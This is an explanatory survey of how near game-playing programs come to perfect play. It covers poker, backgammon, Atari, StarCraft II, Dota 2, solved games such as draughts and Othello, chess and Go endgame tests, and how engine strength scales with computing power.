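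Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play is too short to reliably detect the remaining error. An opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the opponent's average winnings per hand would have a standard error of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb. To be significant at the 95% level, the average would have to be 1.64 standard errors above zero, or about 1.05 mbb. Even an opponent who exploited every flaw in Cepheus would expect to win less than that per hand.

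Another Alberta program, Polaris, had already beaten professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Programs therefore went from superhuman to nearly perfect play in this game in at most seven years. Chess engines have been superhuman for about twenty years, and no one knows how far they still are from perfect play.

No-limit hold'em is far too large for the same calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead built a simple attacking program that has access to its opponent's strategy, works out which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and looks one action ahead. Its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. The best programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb a hand of each other in competition, yet the attacker won several big blinds a hand from them, more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

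Newer programs resist this attacker much better. In a test described in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, the attacker lost 479 mbb a hand to DeepStack, a program that recalculates its strategy during play. The result covers only this attacker, and a cleverer one might still have beaten DeepStack.

### Why safe play can win less

Exploitability and winnings can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose a player on the last round of betting holds an unbeatable hand 20 times and a worthless one 50 times. Each time, the player can bet an amount equal to the pot. A balanced player bets all 20 strong hands and bluffs with 10 of the worthless ones. An exploiting player bluffs with all 50. The table gives their total winnings, in pots:

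| How often the opponent folds | Balanced player | Player who always bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | 30 | 46 |
| Never | 30 | −10 |

The balanced player wins 30 pots whatever the opponent does. If the opponent folds too often, constant bluffing wins 50% more, but it loses money once the opponent stops folding. Libratus took the safe approach and, as Brown et al. explain, largely did not try to exploit the professionals. Each night it identified the bet sizes they had used most, then calculated better replies that would hold up against any opponent. A program could therefore have won more than Libratus's 147 mbb from those four players.

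Provost and colleagues distinguish mistakes that lose money even against a perfect opponent from those, such as folding a little too often, that lose money only when an opponent changes strategy to take advantage. A match against a program that never adapts can measure only the first kind.

This limits what recent benchmarks show. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, lets researchers test programs against its own program. In 2022 that program beat Slumbot, a former competition winner, by 194 mbb a hand over 150,000 hands. General-purpose language models have been catching up with it. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb a hand and GPT-5.3 lost 160, according to Provost and colleagues. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 lost 57 when it could consult a library of poker rules. But Provost and colleagues think language models are still easy to exploit because they choose actions too predictably.

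### Backgammon and the limits of luck

Backgammon players can see the whole board, but dice determine how far the pieces move. Programs evaluate a position by its equity, the average number of points a player can expect to win from it. A move that lowers the equity is an error. According to *eXtreme Gammon*, an article on the program whose evaluations most serious players use, the standard measure of a player's errors is Performance Rating (PR), the average equity lost per decision, excluding obvious decisions, multiplied by 500.

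Perfect play would have a PR of zero. The highest human title, Super Grand Master, requires 2.5 or lower, and only two living players hold it, according to *PureTD* (2026). A PR of 2.5 means losing 0.005 points per decision. On eXtreme Gammon's scale, a PR of 2.5 corresponds to an Elo rating of 2162, and flawless play to 2240, only 78 points higher.

The gap is small because the dice decide so many games. The backgammon server FIBS predicts the stronger player's chance of winning a match to *N* points as

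chance = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*√*N*/2000))

where *D* is the difference in rating. If eXtreme Gammon's ratings are on the same scale, a perfect player would win this often:

| Match length | Against a Super Grand Master (2162) | Against a player rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52% | 70% |
| 7 points | 56% | 91% |
| 25 points | 61% | 99% |

A long match gives luck more time to even out, but no amount of skill would raise the 52% in single games. Detecting such an edge takes patience. One game has a standard deviation of about 0.5 wins, so after *n* games the standard error is 0.5/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the edge must be about 2.8 standard errors. The edge here is 0.0224 before rounding, so

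*n* = (2.8 × 0.5/0.0224)² ≈ 3,900 games

At ten minutes a game, that is 650 hours.

Error rates need much less play because they use every decision instead of one result per game. Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, points out that they still vary from match to match because some matches have harder decisions. They also depend on how a program counts moves. According to *Overall rating*, GNU Backgammon's error rates average 1.4 times those of an older program, Snowie 4, mainly because the two divide by different numbers of moves.

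A bigger problem, as with centipawn loss in chess, is that the program judging the moves also makes mistakes. Analysts can check a judgement with a rollout, in which a program plays the position to the end many times with random dice and averages the results. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, posted in 2025 but describing work from the 1990s, used rollouts to grade the program TD-Gammon. Its average error fell from 0.0120 to 0.0084 when it looked one turn further ahead. *PureTD*, which introduces a new backgammon program, also uses PR but treats points won per game over many games as the ideal way to compare engines.

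### Atari scores

Many Atari games have no opponent to beat, only a score, and some let a player go on scoring almost indefinitely. To compare results across games, researchers use a human-normalised score:

normalised score = 100% × (program − random)/(human − random)

Random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The tester had practised each game for only about two hours, so 100% is far below expert level. The 2019 results of MuZero, a DeepMind program that also plays chess and Go, show how much the scale differs between games:

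| Game | Random | Human tester | MuZero | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 (maximum) | 118% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 (maximum) | 833% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 (maximum) | 2,994% |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 1,674,767 | 10,273% |

MuZero's Pong score of 118% can't get any higher, but it looks unimpressive beside the figure for Atlantis. Averages over the usual set of 57 games have the same problem. If three games with open-ended scores each rose from 10,000% to 70,000%, the mean would rise by about 3,160 percentage points even if the other 54 stayed the same.

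The median is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it depends entirely on the score on the middle-ranked game. If scores were below 1,000% on 28 games and above 5,000% on another 28, improving the score on the one remaining game from 1,000% to 5,000% would raise the median by 4,000 percentage points.

MuZero had a mean of about 5,000% and a median of about 2,040%, but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, had a slightly lower mean and median but was the first to beat the tester in all 57 games. Counting the games above human level, or capping every score at 100%, shows that progress much better. Neither measure can show further improvement once a program beats the tester in every game.

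Human world records are a higher standard than the tester's scores. In 2023 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported a mean score of 10,078%, yet their agents beat the human record in only 24 of the 57 games. Most research since Agent57 has aimed at learning faster or more generally. In 2022 a DeepMind program beat the tester in every game after about a two-hundredth of Agent57's training. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in April 2025, used the same settings for Atari and many other tasks.

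### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In real-time video games, a program can win by thinking better or just by acting faster. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II in December 2018, each by 5–0. DeepMind pointed out that it made fewer actions per minute on average than its opponents and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Critics replied that these averages hid short bursts in battles when its control was faster and more precise than any human could manage with a mouse. AlphaStar could also get information from all visible parts of the map at once, while humans had to move a camera. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, won a later game against a version that had to use the camera.

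DeepMind then restricted AlphaStar to the camera view and at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. In 2019 this version won 61 of 90 games against strong players online and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This was much less one-sided than the earlier 10–0, but the opponents and the program had changed along with the limits, so the difference doesn't show how much speed had helped AlphaStar. DeepMind could have measured that by finding the speed limit at which AlphaStar won half its games against professionals.

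OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. It lost two games to professional teams in August 2018, then beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. Later that month it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against public teams. That win rate implies a lead of about 890 Elo points over the average team that took part, but it is much weaker evidence of its lead over OG.

The interface was in dispute here too. OpenAI Five read exact positions and health values directly from the game and reacted in about 217 milliseconds on average, close to human speed but without lapses in attention. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so professional teams could not use their practice with the others.

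Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that humans were learning to beat both programs with experience. They suggested this was because neither program's training method was guaranteed to approach an unbeatable strategy, unlike the methods for two-player poker. A new program's high win rate in its first games may partly reflect its opponents' unfamiliarity with it. OpenAI retired its program that year, and DeepMind's main follow-up, in 2023, was a benchmark for learning StarCraft II from recorded games. Neither lab therefore found out how large the margin would have been against professionals who had practised against its program for months.

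## Games and endgames where perfect play is known

Computers have worked out the result of perfect play in draughts, Othello, awari and every chess position with up to seven pieces, so we can count players' mistakes in them directly. The best human draughts player was very close to perfect. Two awari programs that experts thought were nearly perfect got about 15% of their moves wrong.

### Weak and strong solutions

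*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the game-theoretic value of the starting position. In the board game Hex, for example, a short argument by John Nash proves that the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution also gives a method for reaching that value from the start with a reasonable amount of computing. A strong solution gives the value of every position that could arise.

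Weak solutions take much less computation because they can skip most positions. Proving that a game is a draw requires one strategy for each side that guarantees at least a draw. Each strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent could make, but only one reply to each. If there are *b* legal moves at each turn and a game lasts *d* turns, there are *b*^*d* possible games, but each strategy has to cover only about *b*^(*d*/2) of them, the square root of the total. Othello has roughly 10^58 possible games, so each strategy would have to cover about 10^29. Many of those games also pass through the same positions, and Takizawa's proof required searching only 1.5 × 10^18 positions.

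| Game | Year solved | Possible positions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1988 | 5 × 10^12 | first player wins |
| Awari | 2002 | 9 × 10^11 | draw |
| Draughts | 2007 | 5 × 10^20 | draw |
| Othello | 2023 | 10^28 | draw |
| Chess | unsolved | about 10^44 | unknown |
| Go (19×19) | unsolved | 2 × 10^170 | unknown |

Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

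Takizawa's program never loses at Othello, but if its opponent blunders, it may miss the win and only draw. Even a strong solution doesn't help a program choose between two moves that both draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that picks the drawing moves that make it hardest for its opponent to avoid losing. Its opponents almost always made a mistake and lost.

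### Draughts and Marion Tinsley

Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, dominated draughts (checkers) for more than four decades. According to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996), he finished alone in first place in every tournament he played after 1950 except his last. ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* counts seven losses in 45 years, out of many tens of thousands of games. Two of the seven came in a 1992 title match against Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's group built at the University of Alberta.

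Chinook led that match 2–1 after 14 games. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reports that Tinsley, who was 65, blamed jet lag and lack of sleep. Chinook froze in the 18th game, and its team had to resign. Tinsley won the match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta.

Since draughts is a draw with perfect play, a player who loses must have made at least one mistake. (Championship games start with moves drawn by lot from a list that excludes openings known to lose.) Tinsley therefore made a losing mistake in at least two of the 39 games, or 5%. If he had lost 5% of his games to a perfect player and drawn the rest, he would have scored 47.4%, which is 18 Elo points short of even. His challenger in 1989, Paul Davis, lost nine games to him and drew 23, a deficit of about 100 points. By this measure, Tinsley was further ahead of Davis than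 he was behind a perfect player. In *How Checkers Was Solved*, Schaeffer calls him "only almost perfect". The 18-point figure is a low estimate because Chinook in 1992 could miss mistakes that a perfect player would punish, and a player who set traps might have provoked more of them.

Chinook's later results were nearly all draws. It drew all six games of a 1994 rematch with Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness, and in 1995 it beat the grandmaster Don Lafferty with one win and 31 draws. To solve the game, its developers built a table of all positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until every line they needed reached a known result. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The computing had begun 18 years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

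The finished program cannot lose, but a match against Lafferty would hardly have shown the improvement. Chinook had already played 32 games without a loss, so it could have scored higher only by winning more, and perfect play does not guarantee wins against a careful opponent. We would expect a perfect program to draw almost every game against such an opponent, but an imperfect program can do so too.

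### Othello, awari and small Go boards

In Othello, players place discs and turn over lines of their opponent's discs, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997. Othello is a draw with perfect play, so Murakami must have made a losing mistake in every game. Tinsley lost only two of 39 games of draughts, but a draughts player can often be a piece behind and still draw. An Othello draw requires an exact 32–32 split, so giving up a single disc can lose the game. The number of games lost therefore depends on how much error a player can make without losing, as well as on how well the players play.

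Takizawa's proof also tested a strong Othello engine, Edax. Edax evaluated nearly three million positions ten moves into the game, for ten seconds each and longer if the result looked close. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. Every prediction was correct. Edax must have been very good at judging openings, although many of the 2,587 positions were probably easy to predict. It was less reliable on lopsided positions that seldom arise in real games, and some of these took a surprisingly long time to solve.

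Awari programs did much worse. In this African game, players move 48 stones around twelve pits, and whoever captures more than half the stones wins. In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the value of all 889 billion positions in 51 hours on 144 processors. They then checked eight games that the programs Marvin and Softwari had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad, which people had expected to be nearly optimal.

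Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, and each lost about a quarter of a stone per move. Some mistakes came as early as the third move, in the programs' stored openings. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the deciding game and still won. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to their table by about 27 stones to 21. Both programs already had tables for positions with 34 or fewer stones, so they would fall behind by that much before a third of the stones had been captured. Experts had also misjudged the openings, believing that only one reply to the best first move was safe when three were.

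For Go, perfect play is known only on small boards. On a five-by-five board, solved in 2002, Black can start in the centre and take every point. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* also lists six-by-six boards and a seven-by-seven variant called killall Go as solved. We can learn little about full-size Go from these results. A fair komi would be 25 points on the five-by-five board, compared with about seven on the full board, because Black's first stone dominates a small board and no single stone can dominate a large one.

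### How chess endgame tables work

Chess gets simpler as pieces leave the board, so programmers can solve its endings. They list every legal arrangement of a set of pieces, such as king and queen against king, once for each side to move. They label every checkmate as a loss for the side to move, then work backwards, labelling more positions as wins or losses until they can add no more labels. The remaining positions are draws.

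A capture in chess leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller endgame tables first. revoof announced the first free set for seven pieces, counting the kings, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, and work on eight is under way. In one seven-piece ending, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence.

These tables show how often humans go wrong. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, checked 24.6 million moves by amateurs online and 880,000 by players in top international tournaments, all with six or fewer pieces on the board. They left out lost positions, where no mistake is possible. For the rest, they compared how often players went wrong with *β*, the share of legal moves that were mistakes. A simple formula fitted well:

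error rate = *β*/(*c* − (*c* − 1)*β*)

Here *c* is how many times likelier a player is to choose any one sound move than any one mistake. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives these error rates:

| Legal moves that are mistakes | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

The amateurs also had much less time to think. Even so, the difficulty of the position mattered more than the player's rating. Players rated 2700 made more mistakes when 90% of the available moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. We can therefore learn little from an error rate unless we know how hard the positions were.

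### Leela and Stockfish against the tables

Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, gave Leela Chess Zero all the three-piece and four-piece positions from nine types of ending, provided that at least one legal move was a mistake. Haque also tested a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, a difficult five-piece ending. Leela's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses both to look ahead. Haque tested the network alone and with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 positions per move. The table shows mistakes per 100,000 positions:

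| Ending | Network alone | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces | 231 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Five pieces | 1,857 | 86 | 52 | 28 |

With three pieces, Leela's network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions, and search removed them all. With four pieces and the largest search, Leela made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions. An earlier, less-trained version of the network made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions, and even when searching 1,600 positions it made more mistakes than the strong network did without search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero matched the true values of a solved game when it could search, but not with its network alone.

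The extra piece made search less effective. Raising the search from 400 positions to 1,600 cut mistakes to an eighth with four pieces, but only to a third with five. At those rates, cutting them to a tenth would take about five times as much search with four pieces and 17 times as much with five. However, Haque chose a particularly hard five-piece ending, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adding a piece.

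*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used a wider range of five-piece endings. Across all positions, the error rate of Leela's network rose from 0.9% with four pieces to 1.7% with five, and Stockfish's rose from 1.5% to 1.6%. These rates are for the networks without search, and the researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below full strength. Both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers added a search of 400 positions.

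More search can also make a move worse. In one of Haque's five-piece positions, Leela's network suggested a winning rook move. After examining 36 positions, the search switched to a king move that only draws, and it did not settle on a winning move again until it had examined 80,187. Leela scores a move by averaging the network's estimates of the positions that follow. If most of those estimates are wrong in the same direction, adding more of them reinforces the wrong choice until the search reaches the actual result.

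In a championship game, Leela would search more than 80,187 positions almost at once, but some errors persist through much longer searches. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in a famous composed puzzle after searching 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of that search on a different first move, because the solution involves a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

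### KataGo against an exact solver

Go positions don't get simpler as the board fills up, so nobody can build similar tables for Go. Late in a game, though, the remaining points may lie in small regions that no longer affect each other. A solver can then analyse each region on its own and calculate which is most urgent. This is far quicker than searching every order of play on the whole board.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 puzzles that two mathematicians had published in 1994. White moves first in each and can win by half a point. Husna and Müller also made a version with clearer borders between the regions, and collected easier positions by playing some puzzles out perfectly or by removing regions from one of them. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move:

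| Positions | Number | Network alone | 100 positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Puzzles with clearer borders | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| From perfectly played games | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Parts of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 positions, and the strong network's success rate rose at first but later fell. In one puzzle KataGo never found the only winning move, even after searching 200,000 positions, and it estimated White's chance of winning at 30–34% when the true figure was 100%. KataGo had trouble with long corridors of nearly equal value and was too biased toward captures.

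KataGo also played out won positions against the solver and held the win in 109 of 120 games (91%) from the perfectly played set. It lost at least one point in each of the other 11, an average of about 0.1 points per game over all 120. If the old three-stone saying is right, KataGo falls about 13 points short of perfect play and must lose nearly all of those points earlier in the game, where no solver can check it.

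The puzzles also show that self-play ratings are a poor measure of how close a program is to perfect play. In the same study, KataGo's strong network was rated about 6,400 points above the weak one, a gap at which the weaker side should almost never win. Yet without search, the strong network solved about 13 of the 22 original puzzles and the weak one about nine. KataGo now has stronger networks, which may do better.

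### From endgames to whole games

We can't get an error rate for full chess by extending the trend from small endings. Between four and five pieces, the error rate of Leela's network rose eightfold in Haque's test and about twofold in Sadmine and colleagues'. If it kept growing that fast, it would exceed 100%, which is impossible, by seven pieces at Haque's rate and by eleven at Sadmine's. The test positions are also unlike those in real games. Haque included every legal position, even odd ones, in which at least one move was a mistake, whereas many positions in ordinary games have plenty of moves that keep the result the same.

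Endgame mistakes seem to have little effect on top engines' results. According to a remark quoted by Raphexon (2021) in *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?*, giving Stockfish perfect six-piece tables adds less than 10 Elo. This fits Haque's finding that search fixes almost all errors in simple endings. In the middle of a game, search cannot reach the end, so an engine has to rely on estimates like the ones Leela and KataGo got wrong. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions built to copy Nim, with its odd-or-even rule, and Leela's network misjudges them. Such positions are rare in real games, but nobody knows how many ordinary positions depend on an equally exact rule.

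For full-size Go, games between copies of the same engine provide some direct evidence. With a half point in the komi, the same colour would win every game under perfect play, but Haque, Husna and colleagues point out that both colours win in practice. If White won 55% of KataGo's games against itself and Black won 45%, at least 45% of the games would contain a mistake that changed the winner, though that mistake could be as small as one point.

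This test is much less informative in chess, because the best engines draw almost every game they play from balanced positions. As with Chinook, the draws could mean that the engines are nearly perfect, or that most of their mistakes do not lose the game. Go could have a similar test if komi were a whole number. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (*The Game Is Not over Yet*, 2020) argue that komi is meant to make a perfectly played game a draw. With the right whole number, a perfect engine would draw every game against itself, and any win would prove that the engine had made a mistake. But draws would not prove that it played perfectly, since copies of an engine overlook the same moves.

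## How strength grows with computing power, and forecasts built on the trend

Doubling the computing power behind a game-playing program has added about 10 to 150 Elo points, depending on the game, the program and how much power it already had. Over a limited range, the gain per doubling is steady enough to fit a straight line, and people have extended such lines to predict when programs would beat champions and how strong they would become. But a straight line doesn't show where the gains will end. In small games where perfect play is known, the line stayed straight almost until programs played perfectly.

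### The same engine with more time

When a program plays copies of itself that search more or less deeply, the players differ only in computing power. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran such tests in the 1970s with the chess machine Belle, setting how many half-moves (moves by one side) each copy could look ahead. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that an extra half-move added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. The gains shrank above 2000, where Belle was looking more than seven half-moves ahead. The computer scientist Monty Newborn later found a similar slowdown at greater depths.

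To convert half-moves into doublings, we need to know how much more computation an extra half-move takes. A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, but programs can skip lines that could not change their choice. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) explain in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that, with this shortcut, each extra half-move takes about six times the computation. That is about 2.6 doublings, so Belle gained about 77 Elo per doubling.

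In 2013 Diogo Ferreira ran 24,000 games between copies of the engine Houdini that searched from 6 to 20 half-moves deep. A line fitted to the results rose by 66.3 Elo per half-move, or about 930 over the whole range. That is a third of Belle's gain per half-move, but modern engines skip far more lines, so each extra half-move takes them less computation. Houdini gained 66 Elo per doubling of computation if each extra half-move doubled the computation needed, or 42 if each tripled it. A fitted line gives only an average, so it can hide a gradual decline in the gain per half-move, which matters when extending the line to perfect play.

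Other estimates of the value of a doubling vary widely:

| Date | Test or estimate | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Belle, rated 1400–2000 | 77 |
| 2003 | Swedish rating list | 35 |
| about 2014 | top engines in general | 30 |
| 2016 | Komodo, from 10 to 20 seconds | 144 |
| 2016 | Komodo, from 20 to 40 seconds | 133 |
| 2026 | Stockfish 18, from two processor cores to four | 10 |

In *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, Nerici (2003) thought Thompson's figures were higher than the Swedish list's partly because Belle had played itself. *The New Chess World Champion* gives an estimate of 30 Elo per doubling and says the estimate was 50 ten years earlier. The Komodo figures in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* show that the gain depends more on the thinking time before the doubling than on the date. An engine with only ten seconds misses a lot that it would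 find in twenty. One forum contributor bet that a doubling then worth 70 Elo would be worth about 50 in 2017, but such a bet can be settled only if the thinking time is specified.

A contributor to the Komodo thread fitted a curve that levels off. Kai Laskos took it to mean that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from extra thinking time. Stockfish is now in that range and still gains a little from extra time, although it is a different engine and evaluates positions better.

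Much of the decline in Elo gained per doubling in chess comes from draws, which shrink rating gaps between strong engines. In the 2026 test, Stockfish drew about 90% of its games. Counting only decisive games would raise its gain from 10 Elo to about 103, more than Belle gained from a doubling.

Draws can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also shrink in Go. In tests that Grace collected, doubling the search of Go programs from around 2008 added about 100 Elo in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. Chess engines also gain less from some kinds of help than they used to. Perfect tables for endings with up to six pieces added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 8 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15, according to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish measurements. Those games started from openings that favour one side, which reduces draws.

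### Hex and the end of the line

Nobody can follow the curve for chess as far as perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex instead. Players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to nine by nine.

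Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from three by three to nine by nine. The smallest had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. The networks learned by AlphaZero's method, playing themselves with the help of a search and training on the results. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and rated them from about 700 million games, with perfect play set at zero Elo.

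On every board, the best strength available for a given amount of training computation stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in computation, and went flat again at perfect play. That is about 150 Elo per doubling, so a program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent should score about 70%.

Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it with a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent holds two-thirds of all the numbers, and so has the highest one two-thirds of the time. Hex players might likewise be sampling from a pool of strategies, but Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

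Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A 9 by 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the same factor held on larger boards, 11 by 11 would take about six days, 13 by 13 about 300 days, and 19 by 19 nearly 100,000 years. Jones tested this kind of extrapolation within the range of the experiment by using results on smaller boards to predict results on larger ones. The errors fell quickly as more small boards were included in the fit.

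Training and search can also replace each other. On the nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training made up for about fifteen times less search. A network that needs to search 150 positions per move could therefore be replaced by one with ten times the training that searches 10. This surprised Jones at first, because search seems to take much less computation than training. But a search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Extra training suits a program that will play millions of games, since it is trained once but searches at every move. For a single important match, adding search may take less computation.

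Each network's strength also levelled off eventually as its search grew, following an S-shaped curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted some of Jones's results with a formula that allows bends, and accurately predicted the results for larger searches. Such a formula can predict a levelling-off only if the data used to fit it already show signs of one.

### Power laws in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They describe strength by a number *γ*, chosen so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. A player three times as strong as another scores 75%. Elo is this number on a logarithmic scale:

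Elo = 400 × log10(*γ*)

A straight line of Elo against the logarithm of computation *C* is therefore the same thing as a power law, *γ* ∝ *C*^*α*. The expected score of player A against player B is

expected score = 1/(1 + (*C*_B/*C*_A)^*α*)

The exponent *α* was 0.55 for both games. Doubling the computing power therefore multiplies the odds by 2^0.55, or 1.46, for a score of 59%. For Hex, *α* is about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why it is so much higher, but suggest that the game or the shape of Jones's networks could be the cause.

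Their largest Connect Four programs came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver. The trend was straight up to that point and then went flat, and the first nine-tenths of the line gave no sign of where it would stop. Continued progress in chess is likewise compatible with a ceiling just ahead or very far away. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that engines may keep improving through many more orders of magnitude of computation. They may, but a straight trend is weak evidence for it, since Connect Four had one too.

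A trend can also break well short of perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that larger networks played draughts and Oware (another name for awari) better up to a certain size, and then worse. In these two games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at those positions but worse at the early ones that decide the game. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the cause wasn't a ceiling in the game. If the researchers had tried only one set of settings, they could have mistaken a fault in the training for the limit of the game.

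Small networks could also have held back famous programs. Neumann and Gros found in 2022 that the best network size grows with computation to the power of about 0.62. By that rule, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times too small for the training they received. The rule may not carry over from Connect Four to Go and chess. If it does, the long, nearly flat ends of those programs' training curves are weak evidence of how much was left to learn.

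The best test of forecasting so far comes from single-player video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, turned two of them, Starpilot and Craftax, into contests by giving every program the same set of levels and counting the higher score on each as a win. They fitted a line to the Elo ratings of programs trained with up to 10^17 arithmetic operations, then trained new ones with 10 and 100 times as much:

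| Game | Training | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1152 | 1111 | +41 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1393 | 1312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2043 | 2088 | −45 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2267 | 2186 | +81 |

At 100 times the training, the forecasts were about 80 Elo too high in both games. The forecast gains over that range were 482 and 448 Elo, so the programs gained about a sixth less than expected. Part of the shortfall may be because the researchers also had to predict the best network size for the final runs, and their prediction may have been off. Forecasts of the average game score were much less accurate than forecasts of Elo.

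The slopes in these experiments are surprisingly similar, apart from Hex:

| Game | Elo per tenfold training | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 154 |
| Connect Four | 220 | 66 |
| Pentago | 220 | 66 |
| Starpilot | 241 | 73 |
| Craftax | 224 | 67 |

### Hardware and software

Over the decades, programs gained from both faster computers and better programming. Grace found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year for four decades, and Go programs by about one handicap stone a year for three. Hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the improvement in both games, though the estimates were very rough. Grace multiplied the number of times computer speed had doubled by the strength gained from each doubling, and credited software with the rest.

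How much of the progress came from hardware depends heavily on how many Elo points each doubling of computing power adds. *The New Chess World Champion* counts nine doublings in the 18 years after Deep Blue's win and multiplies by 50 Elo to get 450, about all the progress in that period. That would leave almost nothing for software, although the article says that algorithms improved too. At 30 Elo per doubling, hardware would account for 270 points and software for the other 180.

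Hardware and software often change at the same time. In 2008 the Swedish testers moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average engine's rating rose by 120 points. Rybka 3 joined the list at the same time, so a reader of that list alone could credit the jump in the top rating to either the new hardware or the new engine. On CCRL's list, where the hardware had not changed, Rybka 3 produced a large jump by itself.

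Rating lists that run old and new engines on equivalent machines measure software progress more cleanly. On CCRL's lists, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 Elo stronger than Rybka 1.1, the 2006 version. Stockfish 17.1 is now about 580 Elo ahead of Rybka 4.1 on the blitz list, but with twice as many cores. Grace estimated from CCRL results that doubling the cores adds 30 to 60 Elo. If so, software improvements added 520 to 550 Elo in about 14 years, or nearly 40 a year.

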